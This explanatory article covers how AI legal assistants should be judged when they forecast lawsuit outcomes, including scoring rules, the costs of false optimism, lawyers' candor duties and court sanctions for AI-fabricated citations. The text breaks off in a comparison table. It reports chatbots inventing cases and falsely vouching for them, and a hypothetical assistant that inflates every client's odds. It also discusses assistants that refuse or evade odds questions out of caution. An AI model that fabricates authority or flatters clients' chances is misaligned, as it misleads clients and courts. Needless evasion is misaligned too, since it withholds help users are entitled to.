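# Candor and calibration when an AI legal assistant predicts litigation outcomes

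## What a litigation forecast is and how it is scored

An AI legal assistant is a system built on a language model that answers legal questions, drafts documents or assesses cases for a lawyer or a litigant. Many people who use one want to know how their lawsuit will end. A litigation forecast gives the probability, based on what anyone can know today, that a particular result will happen by a particular time. An honest forecast needs candor, which means giving the client the best available estimate even when it is unwelcome. It also needs calibration, which means that the probabilities match results over many cases, so that clients given a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be sincere but badly calibrated, or can shade a well-informed estimate to please a client.

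People made such forecasts long before they had software for it. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), a study of US court files, lists some of the decisions that rest on them. A plaintiff decides whether to file, a defendant weighs a settlement offer, and a lawyer advises on a motion that could end the case before trial. An insurer sets its reserve, the money it puts aside for a claim, and a litigation funder prices a claim. Funders are outside investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds, and they typically get nothing back if the case fails. Almost all the patent funders interviewed for GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2024), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, said they back 5% or fewer of the cases they consider. Plaintiffs' law firms now use AI for similar sorting, to find the cases most likely to bring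 a large jury award, according to PYMNTS's trade-press article *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026).

Private individuals also ask AI chatbots to assess their cases. The British law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26, and 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 16.3% of those 1,428 had used an AI chatbot for help with their dispute. Most often they wanted to know their rights and options, and many wanted help with a letter. But one person described a possible medical negligence claim and sought an assessment of it by asking whether the chatbot agreed with their view. Only 77 people shared their conversations, and they chose which ones to share, so the survey cannot show how common that kind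 of question is.

### Forecasts, statements of law and arguments

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant about a deposit that the landlord has kept. "Landlords here have 30 days to return a deposit" is a statement of law. "You have about a 65% chance of getting it back in small claims court" is a forecast. "The landlord took these photographs after the next tenant moved in, so they prove nothing" is an argument for one side. One answer may contain all three in the same confident tone, but a reader needs to check them in different ways. Anyone can compare the statement of law with the statute today. The argument has no single correct version, since competent lawyers differ over strategy, but its facts and citations still have to be real. The forecast can't be checked until the result is known, and even then one result is little evidence of whether 65% was a good estimate.

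Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, divide legal AI along similar lines, into information processing, work that takes creativity or judgment, and prediction. They argue that evaluating legal AI gets harder as the right answer becomes less clear and as more of the relevant facts are unavailable to the system. The preamble to the legal profession's conduct rules, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, similarly describes the lawyer as an advisor who explains the client's rights and their practical implications, an advocate who presses the client's position, and an evaluator who examines the client's affairs and reports on them. A client who reads the advocate's brief as if it were the evaluator's report will come away too hopeful, because even a superb argument leaves a 30% chance of winning at 30%,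 or perhaps raises it to 35%.

Stating the law and forecasting a result overlap more than the deposit example suggests. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. defined the law in 1897 as a prediction of what courts will do, as Lera and colleagues recall. Legal theorists have since distinguished easy cases, in which the rules settle the result, from hard ones, in which they do not. A correct statement of the law comes close to being a forecast in an easy case, but even a perfect statement can leave the outcome of a hard case very uncertain. The result of a hard case will also depend on witnesses, the judge and how long each side can afford to fight.

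A forecast also has to be made before the result is known, and much of the research described as prediction doesn't meet this requirement. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline Mcbride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. Many of the others gave the model the text of the judgment, including the verdict. High accuracy on that task is not evidence that a model can predict the outcome of a pending case.

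### What counts as winning

"You have a 70% chance of winning" has no definite meaning until someone defines winning. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues had 481 US attorneys each name a minimum goal in a case set for trial and then estimate the chance of reaching it. According to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, the attorneys described "a win situation in terms of your minimum goal" for the case. Such a goal could be a verdict, a sum of money, or a settlement better than some figure. This fits what clients care about, since a plaintiff who recovers $10,000 after hoping for $200,000 has won only in a formal sense. But each lawyer chooses the goal, and a modest goal is easier to reach, so one lawyer's 70% may describe a much weaker case than another's.

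Researchers who work from court files need a fixed rule for classifying outcomes. Lera and colleagues counted a judgment for the plaintiff as a win, a judgment for the defendant or a case-ending dismissal as a loss, and a settlement as a separate result. Across 102,721 civil cases, 22% ended in a plaintiff win, 44% in a loss and 34% in a settlement. These percentages are base rates, which measure how often a result occurs in a class of similar cases. A forecaster starts from the base rate and adjusts the estimate as the facts of the particular case warrant.

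In the same files, the plaintiffs' success rate depends on how settlements are counted. Plaintiffs won 22% of all cases, or 33% with settlements excluded, and counting every settlement as a success raises the figure to 56%. An assistant that quotes any of these figures without saying how settlements were counted can mislead a client, even though the figure is accurate. The loss figure is somewhat too high because settlements that appear on the docket only as dismissals were recorded as losses. Rates may also differ considerably between all civil suits, contract suits, and contract suits in one county court, and narrower classes have fewer cases to count.

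A forecast should also specify when the outcome is measured. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) raises the question of whether "outcome" means the first ruling or the result after all appeals. One patent funder told GAO that cases typically take three to four years to reach trial and that 30% of cases won at trial are lost on appeal. At that rate, a 60% chance of winning at trial is a 42% chance of winning a judgment that survives appeal.

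Even if a judgment survives appeal, the client may not receive any of the money. Some patent funders take two to three times their investment before the patent owner receives anything. If a funder invests $3 million and is owed three times that amount first, it takes all of an $8 million award. A useful forecast for that owner would therefore be something like "a 40% chance of an award above $9 million, after any appeal, within six years".

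### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, across the many cases where it states confidence *p*, it is right in a fraction *p* of them. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one client losing after hearing "70%" does not show that the forecast was wrong. If the forecaster is calibrated, about three in ten such clients will lose. The kind of overconfidence that matters most here is stating chances of success that are higher than the share of cases that succeed.

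Discrimination is the ability to rank cases that win above cases that lose. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a win-or-lose forecast, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen winning case was given a higher probability of winning than a randomly chosen losing case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

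The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower is better. If clients win 50 of 100 cases and a forecaster gives every case a 70% chance of winning, each win adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each loss adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the average is 0.29. A second forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The first scores worse because they are overconfident by 20 percentage points, while the second is calibrated. Both give every case the same probability, so neither helps a client tell whether their case is stronger than the others.

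The Brier score has a further property that makes it useful for testing honesty. Suppose the forecaster really thinks the chance of winning is *q* but states *p*. The expected score, and its slope as *p* changes, are

$$S(p) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

$$S'(p) = 2(p-q), \text{ which is zero only at } p = q, \text{ where } S \text{ is lowest.}$$

Forecasters worsen their expected score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it, such as the average of the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap. Under that score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do best by exaggerating.

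Honesty cannot remove the last term of the first line, *q*(1 − *q*). *Darts Analysis* (2025), a paper on darts forecasts, illustrates this with a fair coin, for which a forecast of 50% is exactly right but still scores 0.25. Brier scores from different kinds of case are therefore hard to compare. Where plaintiffs win 10% of the time, a forecaster who says 10% in every case scores 0.09 on average without knowing anything about the individual cases. The sensible comparison is with a forecaster who always states the base rate for the same cases.

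Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. One sorts the forecasts into bands, say 60–70% and 70–80%, takes the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{share won}_b - \text{average forecast}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in band *b* and *N* is the total number of forecasts. The table adds two more forecasters to the 100-case example. Both forecasters sort the cases into a stronger half, with 40 wins out of 50, and a weaker half, with 10 wins out of 50.

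| Forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every case | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 50% for every case | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% for the stronger half, 20% for the weaker | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 95% for the stronger half, 35% for the weaker | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

As the second row shows, a forecaster can push ECE toward zero by always stating the overall average, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. ECE also depends on the choice of bands, and errors inside a band can cancel. If an assistant says 70% for both contract and injury claims, and clients win 90% of the contract claims and 50% of the injury claims, its ECE on an equal mix of the two is zero, even though its forecasts are off by 20 percentage points for both groups.

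The last row shows the error to worry about with a flattering assistant, which adds 15 points to every client's chances. The ranking of cases does not change, so AUROC cannot detect the inflation. The Brier score is still better than that of the honest 50% forecast because the benefit of sorting the cases outweighs the harm from the inflation. The signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the share of cases won, does reveal the inflation and is +0.15 here. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap next to the Brier score. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

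In their own test, they asked 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to answer 200 multiple-choice questions unrelated to law and give a probability with each answer. The results show that one forecaster can be much more accurate than another without giving much better probabilities. The most accurate model got 82.7% right and had a Brier score of 0.103, while a human volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks among four options at random and gives each answer a probability of 25%.

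In tests like that one, the probability refers to the model's answer being correct, whereas a client wants the probability of winning. When there are only two possible outcomes, it is easy to convert one to the other. If the model is 90% sure the plaintiff will lose, it gives the plaintiff a 10% chance of winning, and the Brier score is the same either way. The AUROC is not the same, because ranking right answers above wrong ones is a different skill from ranking winning cases above losing ones. A good AUROC for the first does not show that the model can do the second.

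### What false optimism costs

Suppose a claim pays $200,000 if the plaintiff wins and nothing otherwise. Going to trial will cost the plaintiff another $30,000, and each side bears its own costs whoever wins. The true chance of winning is 45%, so going to trial is worth 0.45 × $200,000 − $30,000 = $60,000 on average. If an assistant tells the plaintiff the chance is 70%, the trial seems to be worth $110,000, and the plaintiff rejects the defendant's offer of $80,000. The expected loss from rejecting it is $20,000.

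The plaintiff may never notice. In 45 of 100 such cases, the plaintiff nets $170,000 and concludes the advice was excellent. In the other 55, the plaintiff loses $30,000 and may well blame the judge rather than the advice.

The offer breaks even at a 55% chance of winning, so an error does harm only if it moves the estimate across 55%. Telling this client 50% would have cost them nothing. But an assistant that routinely underestimates clients' chances is no more honest than one that routinely overestimates them, since low estimates can also lose clients money. If the true chance were 70% and the assistant said 45%, the client would take $80,000 for a claim worth $110,000.

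Optimism on both sides can also block a settlement. In George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 model, which Lera and colleagues summarize, a dispute goes to trial when the gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance is worth more than settling would save. Suppose the defendant would also spend $30,000 on trial. If both sides know the chance is 45%, any settlement between $60,000 and $120,000 leaves both better off. But if the plaintiff believes it is 70% and the defendant believes it is 35%, the plaintiff wants at least $110,000 and the defendant will pay at most $100,000, so they go to trial and spend $60,000 between them.

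Lawyers can cause this without any software, and follow-up studies have found them overconfident. In Charles Sturt University's *Lawyer confidence is no reliable predictor of case outcome*, Jane Goodman-Delahunty warns that lawyers who misjudge the risks may advise clients to reject reasonable offers. Attorneys now make a similar complaint about their clients' chatbots, saying in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* that AI gives litigants unrealistic expectations and gets in the way of resolving cases. These attorneys are not neutral, since they also complain that clients second-guess them more often, and their complaints do not show how often settlements fail because of AI.

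The arithmetic applies only to a client who is indifferent to risk and delay, and few people are. Someone who cannot afford to lose $30,000 might sensibly accept $50,000 for this claim, and someone who wants a public finding against the defendant might refuse $80,000 even knowing that the chance of winning is 45%. Either choice is the client's to make, but a client who has been told 70% would be making it with an inflated estimate of the chance of winning.

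## Rules on candor to courts and clients

Lawyers in the United States work under two sets of rules about honesty in litigation. The first is their state's conduct rules, which are based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. A lawyer who breaks the state's rules can face discipline, up to losing the license to practice. The second is the courts' procedural rules about what people may file, and judges can punish a breach during the case itself. Both sets let a lawyer argue one side to a judge, within limits, but the conduct rules require a lawyer advising a client to assess the whole case honestly.

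### What a lawyer owes the court

The duty of candor, a lawyer's duty not to mislead a court about law or fact, comes mainly from Model Rule 3.3. Missouri's version is the Missouri Supreme Court's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985). It prohibits lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law or fact to a court and from offering evidence they know is false. A lawyer who knows of legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client must also cite it if the opponent has not.

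This last duty requires a lawyer to disclose adverse legal authority that the other side missed, which ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* acknowledges may seem counterintuitive. The duty is also narrow. When a lawyer asked the North Carolina State Bar about rulings by courts of equal or lower rank, the Bar answered that the duty covers authority that controls the particular court. A lawyer can therefore stay silent about many unfavorable decisions, such as a trial judge's ruling in the next county.

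According to the comments on Missouri's rule, an advocate need not give an impartial account of the law, because the opponent will normally present the other side. But when the opponent is absent, as when someone seeks an emergency order without notice, the lawyer must tell the judge all known material facts, including harmful ones. The same reasoning applies to advice, because a client alone with a lawyer or chatbot hears nobody argue the other side.

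Much of Rule 3.3 depends on what the lawyer knows, which leaves a gap when software does the research. If an AI legal assistant finds the adverse precedent but leaves it out of its summary, a lawyer who reads only the summary does not know of the precedent and has not broken the disclosure rule. A lawyer may also file a fabricated citation, one to a case or quotation that does not exist, honestly believing it is real. Other rules cover part of this gap by requiring lawyers to do competent work for their clients and, in federal court, to investigate before they file.

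The duty to investigate comes from Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Lawyers and people representing themselves who present a paper to a federal court certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that they have no improper purpose, such as harassment, and that existing law supports their legal arguments or they have a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. They also certify that they have evidence for their factual claims, or say openly that they expect to find it, and that they have a reasonable basis for denying the other side's claims. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without thinking about what the signature means. The two rules can apply to the same conduct. In December 2025, a federal court in Oregon cited both when it punished lawyers for fabricated citations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade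 of Horribles*.

### Weak arguments and frivolous ones

Model Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims and arguments. *Meritorious Claims and Contentions*, from the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes, explains in its comments that a claim is frivolous if the lawyer cannot argue in good faith that existing law supports it or should be changed to support it. A claim is not frivolous merely because the lawyer believes the client will lose. The lawyer does not need all the evidence at the start and may expect to get some of it in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents and answer questions. The rule is looser for criminal defense lawyers, who may always make the prosecution prove every element of its case.

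Whether a claim is frivolous depends on the reasoning behind it, and the rules set no minimum chance of winning. A claim with a 5% chance can be proper if it rests on a serious argument that most judges reject, so an assistant that refused to draft the argument because of the odds would be stricter than the rules are with lawyers. A claim can also be frivolous even if it is likely to succeed. A company that sued people for debts they had already paid might win most of its cases because few defendants appeared in court, but it would have no basis for suing.

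### What a lawyer owes the client

Model Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Under the comments in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Advisor* (1985), a client is entitled to the lawyer's honest assessment, which often involves facts the client would prefer not to face. The lawyer will try to keep up the client's morale and may put the advice as gently as honesty permits, but should not withhold it because the client will dislike it. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) notes that some clients ask for an evaluation and others are avoiding the bad news.

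Rule 1.4 adds a duty to keep the client informed. A lawyer in litigation should explain the general strategy and the "prospects of success", according to a comment in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*. The lawyer must also pass on a settlement offer promptly, unless the client has already decided what to do with such an offer. Lawyers can usually wait for a question before giving advice, but they may have to offer advice first if a client plans something likely to have serious legal consequences. If a dispute is likely to end in a lawsuit, the lawyer may also have to mention other ways to resolve it.

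None of these rules requires a lawyer to give a numerical estimate, so "your prospects are poor" may be enough. They require candor but not calibration, so a sincere estimate can satisfy them even if it is far too high. A lawyer who formed the estimate carelessly might violate the duty of competence, but the Model Rules do not require lawyers to record their forecasts and compare them with results.

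The existence of a duty is also poor evidence that lawyers fulfill it. Rule 2.1 had been in the Model Rules for 27 years when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues reported in 2010 that US attorneys were overconfident. The attorneys may have believed their estimates, so the finding does not prove that they broke the rule, but it does show that the rule had not made their estimates accurate.

Slanted advice is also harder to catch than a false citation. An opponent has good reason to check a brief, and a judge reads it. But advice is confidential, and one lost case does not show that it was slanted. Courts and regulators are therefore likely to punish false citations much more often than flattering advice, even if flattering advice is more common.

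### A weak claim with one adverse precedent

Suppose a bakery's new oven fails in its first week, and the owner wants to sue the seller for $150,000 in lost profits. The sales contract rules out claims for lost profits. Six years ago, the state's supreme court enforced a similar clause between two businesses that had negotiated their contract line by line. The bakery owner signed a printed form without discussing it. The owner's lawyer still expects the court to follow the earlier decision and puts the chance of winning at 20%. Taking the case to trial would cost $40,000.

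The lawyer may argue, as forcefully as the facts allow, that the precedent covers only negotiated contracts. The lawyer may also argue that the precedent is wrong. A trial judge cannot overrule the state's supreme court, but raising the point at trial helps keep it available for appeal. Neither argument is frivolous just because it will probably fail. If the lawyer learned that the owner had negotiated the clause, the first argument would rest on a false statement and the lawyer would have to drop it.

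If the seller's lawyer misses the precedent, the bakery's lawyer has to cite it, and can then explain why it should not apply. The bakery's lawyer does not have to mention that courts in two other states have rejected the same distinction, since those courts do not bind this one, but cannot tell the judge that no court has rejected it. The lawyer does not have to tell the judge about the 20% estimate.

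The owner should hear that estimate, or at least be told plainly that the case will probably fail and why. The owner also needs to know that a trial would cost $40,000. On average, going to trial is worth 0.20 × $150,000 − $40,000 = −$10,000, so even a small settlement would be better financially. If the seller offers $12,000, the lawyer must tell the owner. The owner may still decide to sue, perhaps to warn other bakeries about the oven, and the lawyer may then argue the case with full conviction.

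An AI legal assistant might draft a brief and answer the client's question about the odds in the same conversation. A sentence such as "the precedent plainly does not apply to printed forms" could be proper in the brief, but a lawyer who emailed it to the client as the answer to "will we win?" would violate Rule 2.1.

### England and Wales, and Germany

Solicitors in England and Wales have to tell courts more than American lawyers do. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires them to draw the court's attention to relevant cases and statutes they know of that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome. This includes authority that doesn't bind the court, so the bakery's solicitor might have to mention an unfavorable decision by a court of the same rank if the judge was likely to find it persuasive. Solicitors may make only "properly arguable" submissions. They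 may not mislead courts or clients, and they must put clients in a position to make informed decisions about their options.

Germany has a civil-law system, and its lawyers have no general counterpart to the American duty to cite precedent that an opponent missed. German courts work on the principle that judges know the law, so a party's duty of truth mainly concerns facts. Section 138 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires each party to state the facts completely and truthfully, and the federal statute on lawyers prohibits them from knowingly spreading untruths.

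In a 2021 judgment, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a lawyer must explain a planned lawsuit's prospects to the client and say clearly when it is practically hopeless. The duty applies even if an insurer is paying the client's legal costs, when the client has less reason to ask about the prospects and the lawyer can still earn a fee. The three legal systems differ on how much a lawyer must tell the judge, but in all three the lawyer should give the client a fair account of the case.

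### Lawyers who rely on AI

Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise nonlawyers who assist them, and Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers. The Kansas 24th Judicial District's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires a firm's partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep nonlawyer assistants' conduct compatible with the lawyers' own duties. Anyone who directly supervises an assistant has a similar duty. Rule 5.3 fits software awkwardly because it concerns the conduct of a "person". The law firm Joseph, Hollander & Craft nevertheless sees little doubt that an AI program serving a firm's clients would count as a nonlawyer assistant.

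The ABA's ethics committee addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators have borrowed from it heavily. It calls for lawyers to review AI output before they file it and to correct misstatements, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. Rule 3.3 covers only what a lawyer does knowingly, so a lawyer who follows this advice will catch many errors that the rule does not cover.

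The opinion also states that a lawyer should consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision, such as when the lawyer relies on a tool to evaluate potential litigation outcomes. The committee reasons that the client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to the tool. Lawyers also may not rely on AI alone to advise clients. A lawyer may therefore use an outcome-prediction tool, meaning any system that gives a probability or a predicted result for a legal case, but must also form a view of the case. The committee did not set a calibration standard for such tools.

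In the committee's view, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when using a tool designed for legal work, particularly if earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Mississippi's regulators copied this passage word for word into their Opinion 267. A critic in the National Law Review objects that a bar association should not encourage trust in a technology whose main professional risk is "plausible falsehood".

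The allowance is easier to defend for research than for forecasts. A lawyer can look up every case a tool cites and learn within a day how often it invents them, though even a good record does not make the next citation safe to file unchecked. Forecasts take years to check. Suppose a tool gives each of 20 clients a 70% chance of winning, and 14 win. The result matches the forecast exactly, but 14 or more would still win about 13% of the time if each client's true chance were only 55%. Few lawyers will have even 20 resolved forecasts from the same version of a tool, so "prior experience" can hardly ever justify relying on its odds.

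Regulators added to these texts in 2025 and 2026, mostly by applying existing duties to new software. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a formal ethics opinion, lists predicting litigation outcomes among the tasks lawyers now routinely see AI tools perform, and states that AI creates no new ethical duties. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), which took effect on January 8, states that relying on technology does not lessen lawyers' duty of independent judgment. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025) added a paragraph on AI to the preamble of the state's rules and changed the heading of Rule 5.3. The Rhode Island Supreme Court (2026) chose guidelines that are only advisory.

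The State Bar of California has proposed more detailed changes. Its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to Rule 3.3 under which candor includes checking that every cited authority exists and that the lawyer has not misstated it or taken it out of context. Lawyers would also have to verify the authorities they cite to clients, which matters because a client is much less likely than a judge to look them up. The amendments would cover forecasts only through a more general comment on exercising professional judgment about a tool's inputs and outputs. The State Bar took comments on the proposals until August 6, 2026.

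The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) concerns lawyers who receive an opponent's filing that contains unchecked AI output. The proposed opinion addresses whether competence and diligence require these lawyers to find the misstatements and tell the court. Such a requirement would strengthen the adversarial check on briefs, but it would leave the opposing lawyer's advice to their own client unchecked.

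The Alaska Bar Association's opinion on generative AI lists Texas, North Carolina, Missouri, Kentucky and Florida among the jurisdictions that have reached similar conclusions. This agreement is good evidence of what regulators expect from lawyers, but weaker evidence that the advice is sound, because regulators copy from each other and from the ABA, as Mississippi did.

### Whether the duties reach the assistant

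The conduct rules bind lawyers, and the most severe penalty for breaking them is the loss of a law license, which software does not have. *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* (Browning and Brescia) includes an article by Browning whose title begins "Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do". A lawyer who uses an AI assistant must still check the draft and give the client an honest assessment. The company that made the assistant has no duty under Rule 3.3 or Rule 2.1, even if its product wrote the whole draft.

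A person without a lawyer who files a chatbot's brief in federal court personally makes the Rule 11 certification, and a judge can sanction them if they did not make a reasonable inquiry. A litigant who has a lawyer can also be sanctioned for papers they sign. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), available from Justia, the US Supreme Court applied an older wording of the rule and upheld a sanction against a company that had lawyers but signed papers without properly checking its facts.

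Self-represented users therefore have a duty to the court, but they do not have the protection of Rules 2.1 and 1.4, which cover only people who have lawyers. If the bakery owner asks a chatbot about the oven, no lawyer has to tell the owner that the case will probably fail. The owner is also less able than a lawyer to notice a slanted answer.

Laws against the unauthorized practice of law may apply to the assistant or its maker. States generally allow only licensed lawyers to practice law, though they define practice differently. Advising one person about a particular dispute, for example by saying "you have a 20% chance," is closer to what lawyers do than telling the public what a statute provides, which is usually safe. Texas excludes software from its definition of the practice of law if the product states clearly and conspicuously that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice.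 Lawyers who work with such products are also at risk, because Model Rule 5.5 forbids them to help others practice without a license, as Joseph, Hollander & Craft note.

These laws control who may give advice but do little to make it honest. An assistant with the right disclaimer could overstate every user's chances and still meet the Texas exemption. Under general consumer law, a company that advertises accuracy it cannot support risks a claim for deceptive marketing. But that law covers what the company says about its product, and it would be much harder to apply to a single forecast of 40% that should have been 20%.

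Unauthorized-practice laws can even discourage candor. A company that fears them has a reason to make its assistant answer "every case is different" when the bakery owner asks about the odds. The owner must then decide without an estimate whether to spend $40,000 on a trial.

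## Court cases over fabricated citations and AI legal advice

Fabricated citations became a public issue with *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in federal court in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a serving cart had injured his knee. When Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the suit, Mata's lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. In the 2023 *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool for help but remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

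Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they could not find the cases. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a decision called *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. That answer was very weak evidence because the same system had supplied the citation. Schwartz then gave the court shifting accounts of when and why he had asked.

Castel found that two of Mata's lawyers had acted in bad faith by deliberately avoiding the truth and misleading the court, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a guide to sanctions orders by the legal-data company Vaquill. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to six judges named as authors of the fake opinions. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when Avianca first questioned the cases.

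### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

A much larger penalty came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers for $12 million, claiming that they had conned their mother into giving up the business. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer, represented her for free. Because he had no Oregon license, the court's rules required an Oregon lawyer to take part, and Timothy Murphy filled that role.

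On January 31, 2025, Couvrette's side asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. Its next brief, on April 4, cited seven more. That same day, the brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had invented them. Brigandi filed a notice of corrections three weeks later, but Judge Mark Clarke found that it did not acknowledge, explain or amend the affected passages. On May 2, four weeks after the brothers' lawyers pointed out the problem, Couvrette's side filed a third brief with false quotations from real authorities and six more nonexistent cases, bringing the total to 15.

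The brothers' lawyers then asked for sanctions, and Brigandi filed amended briefs. These left out the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law that had relied on them, now without citations. In one place, he removed only the quotation marks around an invented passage. "Rather than a correction, Mr. Brigandi attempted a coverup," Clarke wrote. The edits made the briefs harder to check, because a reader has no quick way to test a statement of law without a citation to look up.

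Clarke's order of December 12, 2025 struck the briefs, fined Brigandi and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The federal rules barred him from fining Couvrette herself, because she had a lawyer and the violation concerned legal arguments, but he found that she shared the blame. The brothers had presented evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and neither she nor Brigandi offered evidence against it. Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes" (ABA Journal, *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*). He also cited an earlier warning about breaches of the court's local rules as a ground for dismissal, according to the Canadian lawyer Stephen Thiele (2026, *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties*).

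Murphy had not written or signed the briefs. He told the court that he had skimmed the first one after Brigandi filed it and had not reviewed the others. On March 23, 2026, Clarke ruled that this lack of involvement was itself a willful violation of the local rules, and he divided the brothers' legal fees between the two lawyers. Vaquill sets out the amounts in the two orders:

| Component | Who pays | Amount |
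|---|---|---|
| Fine: 15 nonexistent cases at $500 each and 8 false quotations at $1,000 each | Brigandi | $15,500.00 |
| 85% of the brothers' legal fees | Brigandi | $80,498.72 |
| 15% of the brothers' legal fees | Murphy | $14,205.66 |
| Total | | $110,204.38 |

Several published accounts give different figures. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes the $110,000 as one lawyer's fine, but two lawyers owe it and about 86% of it is legal fees. Fortune (2026) gives 23 fabricated citations plus eight invented quotations, but the 23 apparently already includes the eight quotations, added to the 15 cases. The eight also leaves out three false quotations attributed to cases that did not exist, which Clarke did not charge for separately. Fortune places the dismissal after the $110,000 sanction, but Clarke dismissed the claims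 three months before he set the fees.

The fines per item came from the Oregon Court of Appeals. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) and the court fined a lawyer $2,000 for a brief containing fabricated cases, a fabricated quotation and fabricated law. Clarke adopted the same amounts but worried that lawyers would treat them as a cost of doing business. If a lawyer saves $3,000 of work by leaving the research to a chatbot, and expects one fake case with an even chance of being noticed, the expected fine at $500 per fake case is $250. Making the lawyer pay the opponent's fees as well raises the expected penalty considerably.

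In July 2026, the plaintiffs appealed later rulings against them on the brothers' counterclaim, and Brigandi asked the court to withdraw the sanctions, saying he had never used AI. No court has decided whether Couvrette's own claims had merit. Clients can also lose because of fabricated citations without such a finding about their own conduct. Fortune reports that the Alabama Supreme Court dismissed a family's appeal in a trust dispute because their lawyer had cited nonexistent cases.

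### Candor after someone finds the error

Two federal appeals courts have linked the severity of a penalty to the lawyer's candor. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It attributed the severity to their "repeated failure of candor" and advised other lawyers that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI".

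The four cases below show how differently courts have treated lawyers who admitted an error and lawyers who did not.

| Case | What was false | Response when questioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building v. Peacock* (federal court, Oregon, 2025) | 2 citations | Prompt admission; the firm and its client gave up the related fees | No sanction |
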